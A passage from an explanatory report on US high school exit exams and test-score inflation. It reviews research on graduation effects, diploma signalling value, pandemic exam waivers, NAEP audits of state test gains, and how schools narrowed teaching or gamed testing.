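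The method also doesn't directly measure how exit exams affect students far from the cut score. The comparison would miss a strong student who studied more because of the exam, or a very weak student who left school before taking it. The studies do show that a pass or fail label can change a student's path even when it reflects a difference of one or two points.

### The Massachusetts science exam

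In 2010, Massachusetts added science to the English and mathematics exams that students had to pass. Students could choose from four science subjects, depending on the course they were taking. *Introducing a High-School Exit Exam in Science* (Mantil, Papay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of students who passed on the first attempt rose from 82% in the class of 2010 to 92% in the classes of 2019 and 2020, and that scores rose in every group of students.

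Better science teaching may explain part of that increase. But Mantil and colleagues also list test preparation, familiarity with the exam and a narrower focus on tested content as possible causes. The next section covers how researchers separate such score inflation from learning.

Schools also changed when students took the exam. JFYNetWorks, an education organisation in Massachusetts, reports that students traditionally took biology in grade 10, but many schools moved it to grade 9 to give them more chances to pass. Other schools put students who were good at mathematics into grade 9 physics for a similar reason. Starting earlier gives borderline students extra attempts without requiring them to know more, but it could harm learning if they are not ready for the course a year sooner.

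Overall results improved, but failure became more concentrated among students still learning English. They made up almost 8% of those who took the science exam but 53% of those who never passed, which implies that an English learner was about 13 times as likely as another student never to pass. English learners also did much worse on retakes. Some had probably learned less science, perhaps because they could not follow lessons in English. Others may have known the science but struggled with the wording of the questions. The exam result is the same in both cases, though a school would need to respond differently to each.

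Low-income students were also more likely to fail than better-off students who had earned similar scores in grade 8. This suggests that the two groups had different experiences in high school. Mantil and colleagues mention unequal access to experienced science teachers and demanding courses. An exam can reveal this inequality, but it can also deny diplomas to the students who received weaker teaching.

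The researchers then compared students just above and just below the cut score. Barely passing increased on-time graduation by 4 percentage points overall. Among girls who had failed the science test in grade 8, it increased on-time graduation by 12 points and graduation within five years by 9 points. Higher-income students who barely passed were also more likely to enrol in college and to finish it, but low-income students were not. Barely passing the mathematics exam also helped only higher-income students finish a four-year degree, although it led some low-income students to enrol in two-year colleges. Because two different exams in the same state had similar effects on college completion, the mathematics result is less likely to be a fluke. Mantil and colleagues suggest that girls who expected to fail gained confidence from passing, which is plausible, but the records don't measure confidence.

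### What a barely earned diploma is worth

Business leaders in Massachusetts had argued that the exam assured them of a graduate's basic skills. If employers value that assurance, they should pay more to workers who have a diploma. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) tested whether they do. The diploma itself cannot make anyone more productive, so if one of two equally skilled people earns more because of a diploma, the difference must come from what employers infer from it. Economists call this difference the diploma's signalling value.

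Clark and Martorell studied students in Florida and Texas who had reached the end of grade 12 without passing the exit exam and then took it one last time. Yettick (2014) reports that there were 89,197 of these "last-chance" students. The researchers focused on those who scored very close to the cut. Students who barely passed were about 50 percentage points more likely to get a diploma than students who barely failed. The gap was 50 points rather than 100 because some students who failed received exemptions or passed later, and some who passed had not met other requirements.

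In the first six years after high school, students who barely passed the exit exam earned about $200 more in total than those who barely failed. Passing raised the chance of getting a diploma by about 50 percentage points, so the effect of the diploma would be about twice as large, or $400 over six years. That is less than 1% of what these workers earned. The estimate is not exact, but an earlier version of the study, *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Martorell and Clark, 2010), could rule out a premium larger than 5% or 6%. Previous researchers had estimated premiums of 10% to 20% by comparing workers with and without diplomas, after adjusting for characteristics such as sex and race. Those estimates probably included differences in ability between the two groups.

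Martorell's earlier study found an earnings loss among people in Texas who worked without interruption after failing. But the loss faded over time, and these steady workers were a selected group. Together, the results suggest that passing at the last minute adds little to wages.

Employers may not need the diploma, because they can interview applicants and watch them work. They may also discount it because applicants can lie about having one and schools have no duty to confirm it. Clark considers both explanations likely. He thinks it much less likely that employers were relying on the exam scores themselves, since firms rarely ask to see the school transcripts that list them.

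This result is evidence against the claim that an exit exam gives employers a useful guarantee. If employers paid more for a diploma because of the exam behind it, someone who barely passed should have earned noticeably more than someone who barely failed. The result also weakens the economic models in which employers know only whether an applicant has a diploma and set wages accordingly. Employers in these two states seem to have known much more than that about applicants, or to have cared less about the diploma.

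In the same data, students with higher exam scores went on to earn more, so the finding does not mean that the skills on the exam are worthless. Earnings rose fairly steadily across the range of scores, with no jump at the passing score. The exam contained information relevant to earnings, but the state discarded most of it by reporting only a pass or a fail to anyone who saw the diploma.

The study also does not compare states with and without exams. An exam could improve the reputation of all local graduates, including those who passed easily, without creating a gap between students who narrowly passed and those who narrowly failed. In *High school exit examinations*, the economist John Bishop (2005) reports some support for this. Students in states with basic-skills exams earned significantly more during their first eight years after graduation than comparable students elsewhere, which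 he attributes to employers thinking better of recent graduates. Baker and Lang, who followed states as they introduced exams, found no consistent effect on wages. Their method better separates the effect of exams from lasting differences between states, though it might miss a small gain.

### When states waived their exams

A dozen states waived their exit exams during the pandemic. In *Educating America* (2024), the GRAD Partnership, a group of nine education organisations, examined graduation rates in nearly 7,000 school districts. Rates in districts in the states that waived exams were about 0.7 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site. The researchers estimate that the waivers allowed 21,000 more students to graduate between 2020 and 2022.

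This is close to the loss of 0.5 to 1 percentage point that Dee and Jacob, and Baker and Lang, found when states added exams, and somewhat below the 1.1% to 1.4% of students whom Martorell estimated the Texas exam had blocked. Estimates from different methods and decades therefore agree reasonably well, and exit exams make no difference to whether most students graduate.

The waiver estimate may include the effects of other changes, because some states and districts also relaxed their grading, accepted late work and dropped other requirements in the same years. If places that waived exams were more likely to do this, some of the 21,000 students owe their diplomas to softer grading. The researchers separately estimated that teaching entirely online for the 2020–21 school year reduced a district's graduation rate by 0.8 points, so the waivers and the school closures had opposite effects.

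A higher graduation rate is also weak evidence of success when a state has just removed one of the conditions for graduating. If 1,000 students have completed their courses and ten of them cannot pass the exam, ending the exam adds ten graduates even though no one has learned more. Robert Balfanz of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on the study, told LA School Report that the overall rise in graduation rates after the pandemic came from relaxed rules rather than educational improvement.

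The ten new graduates may still be better off, and the state may have been wrong to hold them back. Harris reports in *How has the pandemic affected high school graduation and college entry?* that graduation rose more in 2020 for English learners, students with disabilities and Black students. A special education administrator told Harris that state exams had been particularly hard for students with disabilities. We can't tell from the graduation rate whether those students had knowledge they could not show on the test. If they did, the waivers corrected an injustice. If not, the waivers gave them a credential that certified less than before.

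A better test would follow the extra graduates into college and work. Balfanz has urged states to do this with the tracking systems that some already have. The closest evidence comes from the last-chance students in Texas and Florida. In Texas, those who barely passed were more likely to start college than those who barely failed, but no more likely to complete a credential. In both states, the two groups earned about the same. If the students who benefited from waivers are similar, their diplomas gave them a chance at college but little other benefit that appears in the records. That would be a modest benefit, but withholding the diplomas would also have achieved little unless the exam was making other students work harder.

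Changes in other students' effort would take longer to appear. Students who graduated in 2020 had spent most of high school expecting an exam, so the waiver could hardly have reduced their studying before that spring. In Massachusetts, where voters ended the requirement permanently, only two classes have graduated without it, and no class has yet completed all of high school knowing that they didn't need to pass a state exam to graduate.

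### The case for curriculum-based exams

The strongest evidence in favour of exams concerns what Bishop calls curriculum-based external exit exams, such as the baccalauréat in France and New York's Regents exams. People outside the school set each exam on the content of a particular course, and students receive a grade or score rather than only a pass. Bishop distinguishes these from minimum competency tests, which have a single cut score. He calls a system of external exams universal when almost all students take them, not only those applying to college.

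Bishop found that students in countries and Canadian provinces with universal exams of this kind performed better than students in otherwise comparable places without them. The gaps between children from richer and poorer families were also smaller. The economist Ludger Woessmann also found higher achievement in places with such exams, using large international tests and accounting for family background and school resources. This is important evidence for the exams because the international tests carried no stakes, so students had no reason to prepare for them and higher scores are more likely to reflect broad knowledge.

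Bishop compared U.S. states that changed their rules during the 1990s. Achievement rose somewhat in states that introduced minimum competency tests, but it rose more in New York and North Carolina, which introduced universal curriculum-based exams. In a 2019 Fordham Institute study of end-of-course exams, the closest common American equivalent, Adam Tyner and Matthew Larsen found that states using them tended to have slightly higher graduation rates.

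The second kind of exam might work better for two reasons. Under a single cut score, only students near the cut have a reason to change what they do. When an exam has several grades, nearly everyone is close to some boundary, so a strong student can work for the top grade and a weak one can try to move up from the bottom. Teachers also know more clearly what to teach when an exam covers a particular course, whereas a test of grade 8 skills has little to do with most high school teaching.

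Bishop has also suggested that external exams reduce peer pressure against studying. When a teacher grades students against each other, one who studies hard makes the rest look worse, and classmates may punish that student for it. With an external standard, everyone in the class can do well, so students have less reason to discourage effort. Dee and Jacob mention this as one way an exam might help students who were never in danger of failing.

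The evidence behind this case is less secure than the evidence on American graduation rates. Countries with central exams may also have better-trained teachers or parents who care more about school, and statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. The American comparison depends heavily on two states that were also making other changes to their schools in the 1990s. End-of-course exams often count for only part of a course grade, so a finding that they do not reduce graduation is weak evidence of what would happen if students had to pass them.

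The two sets of findings are compatible. The studies of American exit exams mostly measured effects on students at risk of losing a diploma under a single cut score, and found a small loss of graduates with no clear gain in wages. The international studies measured average achievement under graded exams. Both results could occur in one country if a graded exam led most students to learn more while a pass mark on the same exam stopped a few from graduating.

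Grades above the pass mark can motivate students only if someone uses them. In many countries, universities admit students largely on their exam results, so an extra mark can decide where a student goes. American colleges have mostly relied on school grades and separate admission tests, and few employers ask for exit exam scores. A state that copied the format of a European exam without giving colleges or employers a reason to look at the results might get much less of the benefit. Massachusetts faces this choice now, because its graduation council has proposed end-of-course exams but has not decided how much they would count.

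## Checking exam gains against a second test

Rising scores like those on the Massachusetts science exam can't show by themselves how much more students know. An audit test, a second science test that carries no consequences and that teachers have never seen, can help. If students know more science, their scores should rise on both tests. If only the exam scores rise, students have probably just become better at taking the exam.

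American researchers who checked high-stakes tests against audit tests have usually found that scores rose much more on the high-stakes tests.

### How an audit works

Researchers compare how much scores changed on the exam and on the audit test over the same years. Comparing the scores themselves could be misleading, because one test may be harder. The tests also use different scales, so researchers divide each change by that test's standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

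Suppose a state's exam scores rise by 0.40 standard deviations over four years and its audit scores rise by 0.10. Only a quarter of the gain carries over to the audit test. The other 0.30 may be inflation, but it could have other causes.

The tests may cover different material. If a state starts teaching probability a year earlier and its exam has many probability questions, exam scores will rise faster than scores on an audit test that has few, because the students have really learned some probability.

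Students may also not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. If their effort is equally low every year, it lowers the audit score by the same amount each time and leaves the trend unchanged. Effort distorts the comparison only if it changes, which could happen when a state first attaches consequences to an exam, because students may suddenly try harder on that exam alone.

The set of students taking each test can also change. A school that leaves out more students with disabilities, or holds weak students back a year, will raise its average without teaching anyone more.

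Finally, scores on the second test have sampling error. NAEP, the usual audit test, typically samples about 1,750 students in 100 schools for each state, grade and subject, so a different sample would have produced a slightly different average.

### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was one of the first audits of exam gains. It studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that the researchers agreed not to name. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools.

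Scores in this study are grade equivalents, which count a school year as ten months. A score of 3.7 is typical of a student seven months into third grade, when the district tested. The table gives the median school's score.

| | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 (its last year in use) | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 (its first year in use) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
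| Old test, 1990 (given by the researchers) | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The district's own results showed mathematics scores falling by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovering within three years. But students in 1990 scored four months lower on the old test than students had in 1986, when teachers were still preparing their classes for it. After the researchers adjusted for the age of the two tests' national norms, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. In five of the 36 schools, the difference was a year or more.

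The results for reading were less consistent. Students also scored four months lower on the old reading test than students had in 1986, but the median school scored about the same on both tests in 1990. Reading scores on the new test had barely risen since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Koretz and colleagues also checked whether students had put little effort into a test that didn't count. A few weeks after the district's own testing, they gave about 135 students a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind. Scores were within one month of the official ones in every subject, so students were evidently trying. Another group took a test of the same content that included open-ended questions and questions with several correct answers. The researchers first calibrated this test in two other districts to allow for the harder format,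 but students still scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

Changes in the student population don't explain the results either, because the share of minority students hardly changed in the average school. The best explanation is that much of the students' improvement in mathematics was limited to questions like those on the district's current test.

### Kentucky and Texas

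Kentucky offered a better comparison because its state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, was designed to measure much the same skills as NAEP. The state promised money to schools that improved and planned sanctions for others, as Education Week reported. Cech (2008), in *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB*, reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, a 1998 study by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the state's large gains were real. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains were about four times as large on the state test.

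Teachers' accounts fit this pattern. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

An audit can also support a state's claims, as one did for Kentucky's later progress in reading. The state's fourth graders scored higher on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994, but some people suspected that the gain came from leaving out more students with disabilities. A federally funded researcher compared the excluded students with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the researcher found the gain to be as large as first announced.

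The best-known case is Texas, where scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared the state test with NAEP in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). In fourth-grade reading, NAEP scores rose between 1994 and 1998 by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, while gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across groups. Gains on the state test were several times as large as those on NAEP in every comparison, although the two tests covered slightly different years in mathematics.

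Texas students did learn more in some areas. Fourth graders' NAEP mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, well above the national improvement. This progress was real, but scores on the state test overstated it. In the other two comparisons, fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, Texas improved on NAEP by about as much as the rest of the country.

The gap between white and Black students also differed between the two tests. On NAEP, white fourth graders in Texas scored about one standard deviation higher in reading than Black fourth graders in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk considerably. This may be partly because the state test was too easy for some students, who could not score any higher however much they knew. But Klein and colleagues also think it plausible that schools with many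 poor and minority students spent more time on test preparation, which would mean that state scores understated a gap the exam was supposed to reveal.

They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the other two, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on the other mathematics test, so parents could have learned almost nothing from the state results about which of these schools was better at mathematics. The schools were not a representative sample, so this result may not apply to the whole state.

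In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) compared the Texas test and NAEP question by question to find out why their trends differed. NAEP has open-ended questions and lets students use calculators and rulers on some others, but neither fact explained the difference. Among fourth graders, the mix of skills and question formats did explain it, as we would expect if teachers had concentrated on the skills that the state tested, like those in the earlier example of an exam that always covers the same 40 skills out of 100. Among eighth graders, this mix did not explain the faster rise on the state test, whose cause is still unclear.

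### The average gap across states

Texas and Kentucky attracted attention because of their large gains, so they may not be typical. Andrew Ho, a testing researcher, found that scores in 26 states rose by 0.08 standard deviations more on state tests than on NAEP between 2003 and 2005. Jacob found a gap of the same size per two years across four states in the 1990s. In Texas, the reading gap works out to about 0.09 per two years for white students and up to 0.17 for some other students.

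The current estimate comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). The paper uses data from 2009 to 2024 on reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, leaving out the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022 and any period in which a state changed its test or cut scores. This left 628 two-year changes on state tests to compare with the same state's change on NAEP.

On average, state scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Since 2015, state scores have risen by an average of 0.029 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.018.

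The gap is smaller than the earlier estimate of 0.08, but this doesn't establish that inflation has fallen, because the studies covered different states and used different methods. The gap also may not all be inflation. As reardon and colleagues point out, students may really have improved more on the material in their own state's standards than on the material in NAEP.

If the gap persisted for ten years, five two-year periods of 0.05 would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. If 60% of students passed the state test at the start, about 69% would pass at the end, even if NAEP scores had not changed. In a well-known Tennessee study, third graders in small classes outscored those in large classes in reading by roughly the same amount.

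In practice, few state tests would last that long. In about a third of the cases that reardon and colleagues examined, the state changed its test or cut scores between one NAEP test and the next. A new test would probably remove much of the accumulated inflation, as it did in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, but inflation could then start to build again.

### How reliable the audit is

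NAEP is a good audit test for the country but does poorly at measuring a single state's change over two years. The reliability of these two-year state trends is only 0.45 to 0.48, so more than half of the variation between states is noise. In an earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, the reliability was 0.49 for the whole period and 0.38 since 2015.

The typical error in one state's two-year NAEP change is about 0.047 standard deviations, almost exactly the size of the average gap, so if a state's own test rose by 0.05 more than its NAEP scores, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers can detect the average gap only because the errors largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. The large gaps in Texas are much harder to explain as chance.

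To tell whether the states that improve most on their own tests also improve most on NAEP, we have to assume that each state's scores are comparable from year to year. Equating, which is meant to make them comparable, relies on a few repeated questions. If students happen to find those easy one year, the state's average will be too high. Testing every student doesn't reduce this linking error, and states don't publish its size.

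If there were no linking error, the correlation between state and NAEP trends would be 0.45 since 2009 and 0.58 since 2015. The abstract of the May version gave similar figures, 0.47 and 0.61, under the same assumption. In that version's introduction, Reardon and colleagues allowed for linking errors of different sizes and gave a range of 0.6 to 0.9.

For the August version, they estimated the linking error from how unevenly scores moved across grades within the same state. They put the reliability of state trends between 0.49 and 0.61; it would be 0.99 without linking error. Random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and dividing by the square root of the reliability corrects for this. The uncorrected correlation since 2015 is 0.58, so the corrected one is between 0.74 (0.58 ÷ √0.61) and 0.83 (0.58 ÷ √0.49). These are the best current figures, and they suggest that the two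 kinds of test largely agree about which states are improving.

The average gap of 0.05 does not depend on this assumption. Linking error raises some states' scores and lowers others, so it mostly cancels out in the average. When the researchers added increasing amounts of it to their model, the gap hardly changed.

A state's own results are still useful if we discount them heavily. Suppose a state's scores rise by 0.13 over two years, which is 0.10 more than the average state since 2015. The August estimates imply that only about 26% of that extra 0.10 should appear on NAEP, so the best prediction is a NAEP gain of about 0.01 (−0.018 + 0.026). Combining the state result with the state's actual NAEP result gives a better estimate than either alone, with a typical error of 0.027.

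### Stakes or lax security

Richard Phelps, who has recommended more exams for Massachusetts, thinks scores become inflated because schools can see the tests in advance and control how students take them. He thinks this happens whatever the stakes, and that researchers have blamed the wrong cause.

Phelps's main evidence in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* comes from John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who found in 1987 that every state was reporting elementary school scores above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Districts bought the tests, gave them to their own students, and could reuse the same questions every year. Phelps points out that only one of the tests had formal consequences for students, teachers or schools. Outdated norms explain some of the effect, since students can easily beat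 an average set years earlier if achievement has risen. But Cannell also collected reports of cheating, and his findings show that scores can be inflated without formal stakes.

The disagreement is partly about the definition of "high-stakes." Phelps counts a test as high-stakes only if laws or regulations attach serious consequences to the scores. Koretz and his co-authors also count tests whose newspaper coverage puts pressure on schools. Under either definition, a superintendent who wants good publicity has a motive to raise scores.

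In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a 2017 review of a book by Koretz, Phelps makes a stronger objection. He writes that every high-stakes test Koretz has found to be inflated also had lax security. NAEP sends its own staff to supervise students. A gap between a state test and NAEP could therefore come from the difference in security or the difference in stakes, which makes this a fair criticism of the basic method.

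Phelps's figures give his alternative only weak support. He estimated inflation in Cannell's data as how far each state scored above the 50th percentile, adjusted for its NAEP results. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. The difference was larger between states with a high-stakes test, which averaged 11.4 points, and states without one, which averaged 8.2. Both comparisons are weak, because each covers only about two dozen states and the tests with inflated scores were usually not the high-stakes ones. Eight of the ten states with tight security also had high-stakes tests, so the effects of security and stakes are hard to separate.

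The 1991 district study provides a more direct check for cheating. Students did about as well on the researchers' parallel form, which had new questions, as on the official test. They should have done much worse on it if teachers had shown them the actual questions, given them extra time or corrected their answers. Practice on the official test might have helped them a little on the parallel form and hidden a small effect of cheating, but it could hardly have hidden a gap of six or seven months. Students seem to have learned how to answer that type of question, which teachers could teach without breaking any security rule.

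The Texas case is less clear. The state wrote new questions every year, so teachers could not drill last year's answers. But the new questions closely resembled the old ones, and teachers gave the test to their own students. The unexplained gains among eighth graders could have come from cheating, from coaching that Jacob's analysis did not capture, or both.

Phelps also denies that standards-based exams sample a domain, because their writers include at least one question for every standard. But one question can't cover every way of asking about a standard. Phelps quotes an example from Koretz's book in which the writers of a state test always happened to use regular polygons (those with equal sides and angles). A teacher who noticed this could skip irregular shapes, and students would still answer the polygon question correctly. Phelps replies that good question writers are not so predictable,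 and so accepts that predictability would be a problem.

Lax security probably caused much of the inflation that Cannell found and may have added to later cases, but it does not explain the result of the best-controlled study. To tighten security, Phelps recommends outside supervision and frequent changes of questions and question types. Varying the questions would also make narrow coaching less useful.

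### Audit questions inside the exam

Few states have had a proper audit. According to Cech, Koretz told a 2008 forum that officials had often turned researchers away, since it is politically difficult to ask a state's schools chief to let researchers check whether scores are inflated. NAEP also covers only a few grades and subjects and gives no results for individual schools.

In 2010, Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building the audit into the exam, a design they called a self-monitoring assessment. Most questions are of the usual kind. The rest are audit questions, which cover the same standards in ways students could not have practised. For the polygon standard, an audit question might use an irregular shape.

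Suppose students initially answer 60% of the usual questions and 50% of the audit questions correctly. The 10-point difference only means that the audit questions are harder. Three years later, the figures are 75% and 53%. Scores have risen by 15 points on the usual questions but only 3 on the audit questions, so about 12 points of the gain seem to depend on familiar kinds of question.

The same students answer both sets of questions in the same sitting, so differences in motivation, student population or supervision can't easily explain the result. The method can also produce results for individual schools, because every student takes the exam. Koretz and other researchers later piloted it in New York's state mathematics tests.

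Self-monitoring would still miss some problems. If a teacher obtained the whole paper in advance, scores on the audit questions would rise along with the rest. Schools could also prepare for audit questions once they had seen them, so the state would have to keep writing new ones.

### Exams that decide diplomas

None of these figures measures score inflation on an exam that decided who graduated. Most of the tests in these studies put pressure mainly on schools. Kentucky rewarded schools, and the 1991 study tested third graders, who were nine years away from a diploma. Texas students had to pass the grade 10 state test to graduate, but Klein and colleagues audited grades 4 and 8. The 2026 estimate also covers only those two grades, because NAEP does not regularly report high school results for individual states.

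Researchers have, however, used NAEP to study whether students learn more in places with exit exams. Phelps cites a 1990 study by Linda Winfield of the Educational Testing Service, which compared reading scores in schools with and without minimum competency tests. She found no difference in grade 4. In grade 8, scores were higher in schools with the tests, by 0.29 standard deviations for white students and 0.38 for Black students. In grade 11, the differences were 0.06 for white students, 0.26 for Black students and 0.29 for Hispanic students. Most of these differences are large, and nobody was preparing for NAEP. But the schools may have differed in other ways, and if some weak students had dropped out because of the exam, the grade 11 average would have risen without anyone learning more.

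Norman Frederiksen, also of the Educational Testing Service, found that NAEP scores improved more between 1978 and 1986 in states with high-stakes tests. The improvement was 7.9 points for nine-year-olds, 3.1 for 13-year-olds and 0.6 for 17-year-olds. If exit exams were the cause, we might expect the largest gains among the students closest to taking one, so other changes in those states were probably involved. ASCD's *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Student Motivation and Learning* (2003) reported no increase in learning on four independent measures, the opposite of what both studies concluded. The NAEP evidence is therefore too mixed to show that exit exams raise achievement, and we can't use it to measure how far exit exam scores are inflated.

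There is reason to expect some inflation, because students who fail usually spend the following months preparing to retake the same exam, and their schools want them to graduate. Any inflation would be greatest near the cut score, where it affects who gets a diploma. If coaching raised these students' scores by 0.25 standard deviations, the state would in effect have lowered its passing standard by the same amount.

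## What teachers and schools did in response to tests

Teachers and schools can respond to an exam in many ways, but only some lead to learning. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies these responses by whether the resulting score gains are likely to be real. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) explains the classification in more detail.

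Supporters of testing hope that teachers will spend more time teaching, work harder and find better methods. Koretz expects all three to produce real learning, at least up to a point. Cheating produces none, and two other responses, which he calls reallocation and coaching, are harder to judge.

Reallocation means moving time and effort towards whatever the test covers. If a school moves an hour a week from history to mathematics, its students miss some history but probably learn more mathematics, so the higher mathematics score is accurate. Moving time within mathematics is more likely to make the score misleading. Replacing a minor topic with an important one can be an improvement, but dropping topics that the score is supposed to represent inflates the score, as in the earlier example of an exam that always tests the same 40 skills out of 100.

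Coaching means preparing students for incidental features of a test, such as the format of its questions. Koretz's example involves Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle from the other two. If an exam always uses triangles with sides in simple ratios such as 3:4:5, students can memorise the common ratios, as one preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised. A student who has done so can see sides of 6 and 8 and answer 10 without knowing the theorem, but would be stuck on sides of 4 and 6, where the answer is the square root of 52.

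Reallocation leaves the result for each tested skill accurate, but coaching makes it wrong. To discourage coaching, a state would therefore have to change the style of the questions as well as changing the topics every year.

People often call all this "teaching to the test", a phrase that Phelps criticises as ambiguous. It could describe a teacher who adds an hour of algebra or one who has the class memorise 3:4:5.

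### Time taken from other subjects

The No Child Left Behind Act made states judge schools mainly by reading and mathematics scores. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a national survey of 349 school districts from the winter of 2006–07. Since the law took effect in 2002, 62% of districts had increased the time that elementary schools spent on English or mathematics, and 44% had done so while cutting something else. The average increase was 141 minutes a week in districts that added English time and 89 minutes in those that added mathematics time.

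| | Districts that cut time | Average cut in those districts (minutes a week) | Cut as a share of earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 76 | 32% |
| Science | 28% | 75 | 33% |
| Recess | 20% | 50 | 28% |
| Art and music | 16% | 57 | 35% |
| Physical education | 9% | 40 | 35% |

These are large cuts, but for each subject, most districts did not report making one. Spread over all districts, the cuts average about 27 minutes a week in social studies (36% of 76) and about 21 minutes in science.

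Teachers' reports suggest losses of a similar size. *Changes in Instructional Hours in Four Subjects by Public School Teachers* (Morton and Dalton, 2007) used a federal survey of teachers in grades 1 to 4 who taught one class for most of the day. Between 1999–2000 and 2003–04, weekly time on social studies fell from 2.9 hours to 2.5, and time on science fell from 2.6 hours to 2.3. English rose from 10.9 hours to 11.6, but mathematics, which was also tested, fell from 5.7 hours to 5.4. The 2003–04 survey took place only two years after the law, so schools may not have finished adjusting.

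Some of the decline also began before the law, with science falling from 3.0 hours in 1993–94 to 2.6 in 1999–2000. Many states had their own testing programmes in those years, which could have contributed, but a before-and-after survey with no comparison group cannot show why schools changed their timetables. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013) compared states that already judged schools by test scores with states where the federal law introduced the practice, and also found that teaching time shifted towards the tested subjects.

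The US Department of Education disputed that schools were taking time away from other subjects. Its press secretary told Education Week in 2007 that weekly teaching time in grades 1 to 4 had grown by two hours over 15 years. She added that between 2003–04 and 2004–05, a quarter of elementary schools had lengthened teaching time for all students, and that 2% or fewer had made sizeable cuts to art, music or physical education. Morton and Dalton confirmed that total teaching time had grown, by 1.7 hours, but science and social studies lost time over the same period. The department's figures on cuts also cover only one year and leave out the two subjects that districts cut most often.

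Wayne Au's 2007 synthesis of qualitative studies found that tests most often narrowed what teachers covered, but that some led teachers to broaden their content or connect it across subjects. For example, an exam that asks students to write about historical documents gives history teachers a reason to teach writing. A review by Hamilton, Stecher and Yuan, cited by Koretz, found that some schools gave extra teaching to weak students and coordinated their curriculum better between grades.

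These surveys cover elementary schools, which decide how to divide the week among subjects. An American high school could lower the quality of its history and science courses, but it could not easily drop them, because students need the credits to graduate.

### Predictable questions

In 1951, E. F. Lindquist, who helped develop the first standardised achievement tests, warned that whatever a widely used test measured would tend to become "the real objective of instruction". Few American tests had serious consequences at the time. Koretz quotes the warning and adds that teachers now have much stronger reasons to teach to the test.

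Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak (2014) examined individual test questions in three states. Each state tested a few of its academic standards year after year, and students did better on questions about those standards than on others. We would expect this if teachers had studied past papers. It would also happen if the repeatedly tested standards were the most important ones and teachers would have emphasised them anyway, which might be good teaching.

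Researchers know more about reallocation than about coaching. Koretz says that few studies have examined the small details of particular tests that coaching would exploit. Several surveys have found that teachers copy the state test's question formats and marking rules in their own lessons, but they can't establish how much of a class's gain came from doing so. Format practice can be harmless or even useful. If a test uses a layout so strange that it confuses students who know the material, showing them the layout in advance makes their scores more accurate.

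### Choosing whom to teach and whom to test

When a state judges a school by its pass rate, the school gains nothing if a very weak student improves but still fails. With a cut score of 60, raising one student from 20 to 45 leaves the pass rate unchanged, while raising another from 58 to 60 adds one pass. A school that cares only about the rate will give its extra tutoring to students like the second one.

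Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) found that in Chicago, after the city and then the federal government began judging schools by how many students met a standard, scores rose for students in the middle of the range, but the weakest students gained little or nothing. This may be less of a problem with exit exams, because the school loses a graduate whenever a student fails and every student has a personal reason to want help. But a school with few tutors would still produce more graduates by helping the students who need the least help to pass.

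Schools can also raise their results by changing which students' scores count. If 90 students average 60 points and ten others average 30, leaving out the ten raises the school's average from 57 to 60. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) cites three studies that found schools placed more students in special education when test scores began to matter. Districts often excluded those students' scores from official results. The timing of these placements is suspicious, although a school under pressure may also look harder for students who need support.

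The economist David Figlio found that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during official testing periods. It is harder to think of an innocent explanation for this. Figlio and Joshua Winicki also found that some schools served meals with more calories on test days. The extra food may have helped students concentrate, but their scores that day would not represent how they usually performed.

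Schools cannot use these methods as easily to raise exit exam results, because a student who never takes the exam cannot graduate. But they can change when students take it, as Massachusetts schools did when they moved biology to ninth grade.

### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Jacob and Levitt looked for signs of cheating by teachers in students' test answers, because surveys are of little use when teachers have strong reasons to deny it. They had every answer that Chicago students in grades 3 to 8 gave on the city's multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000.

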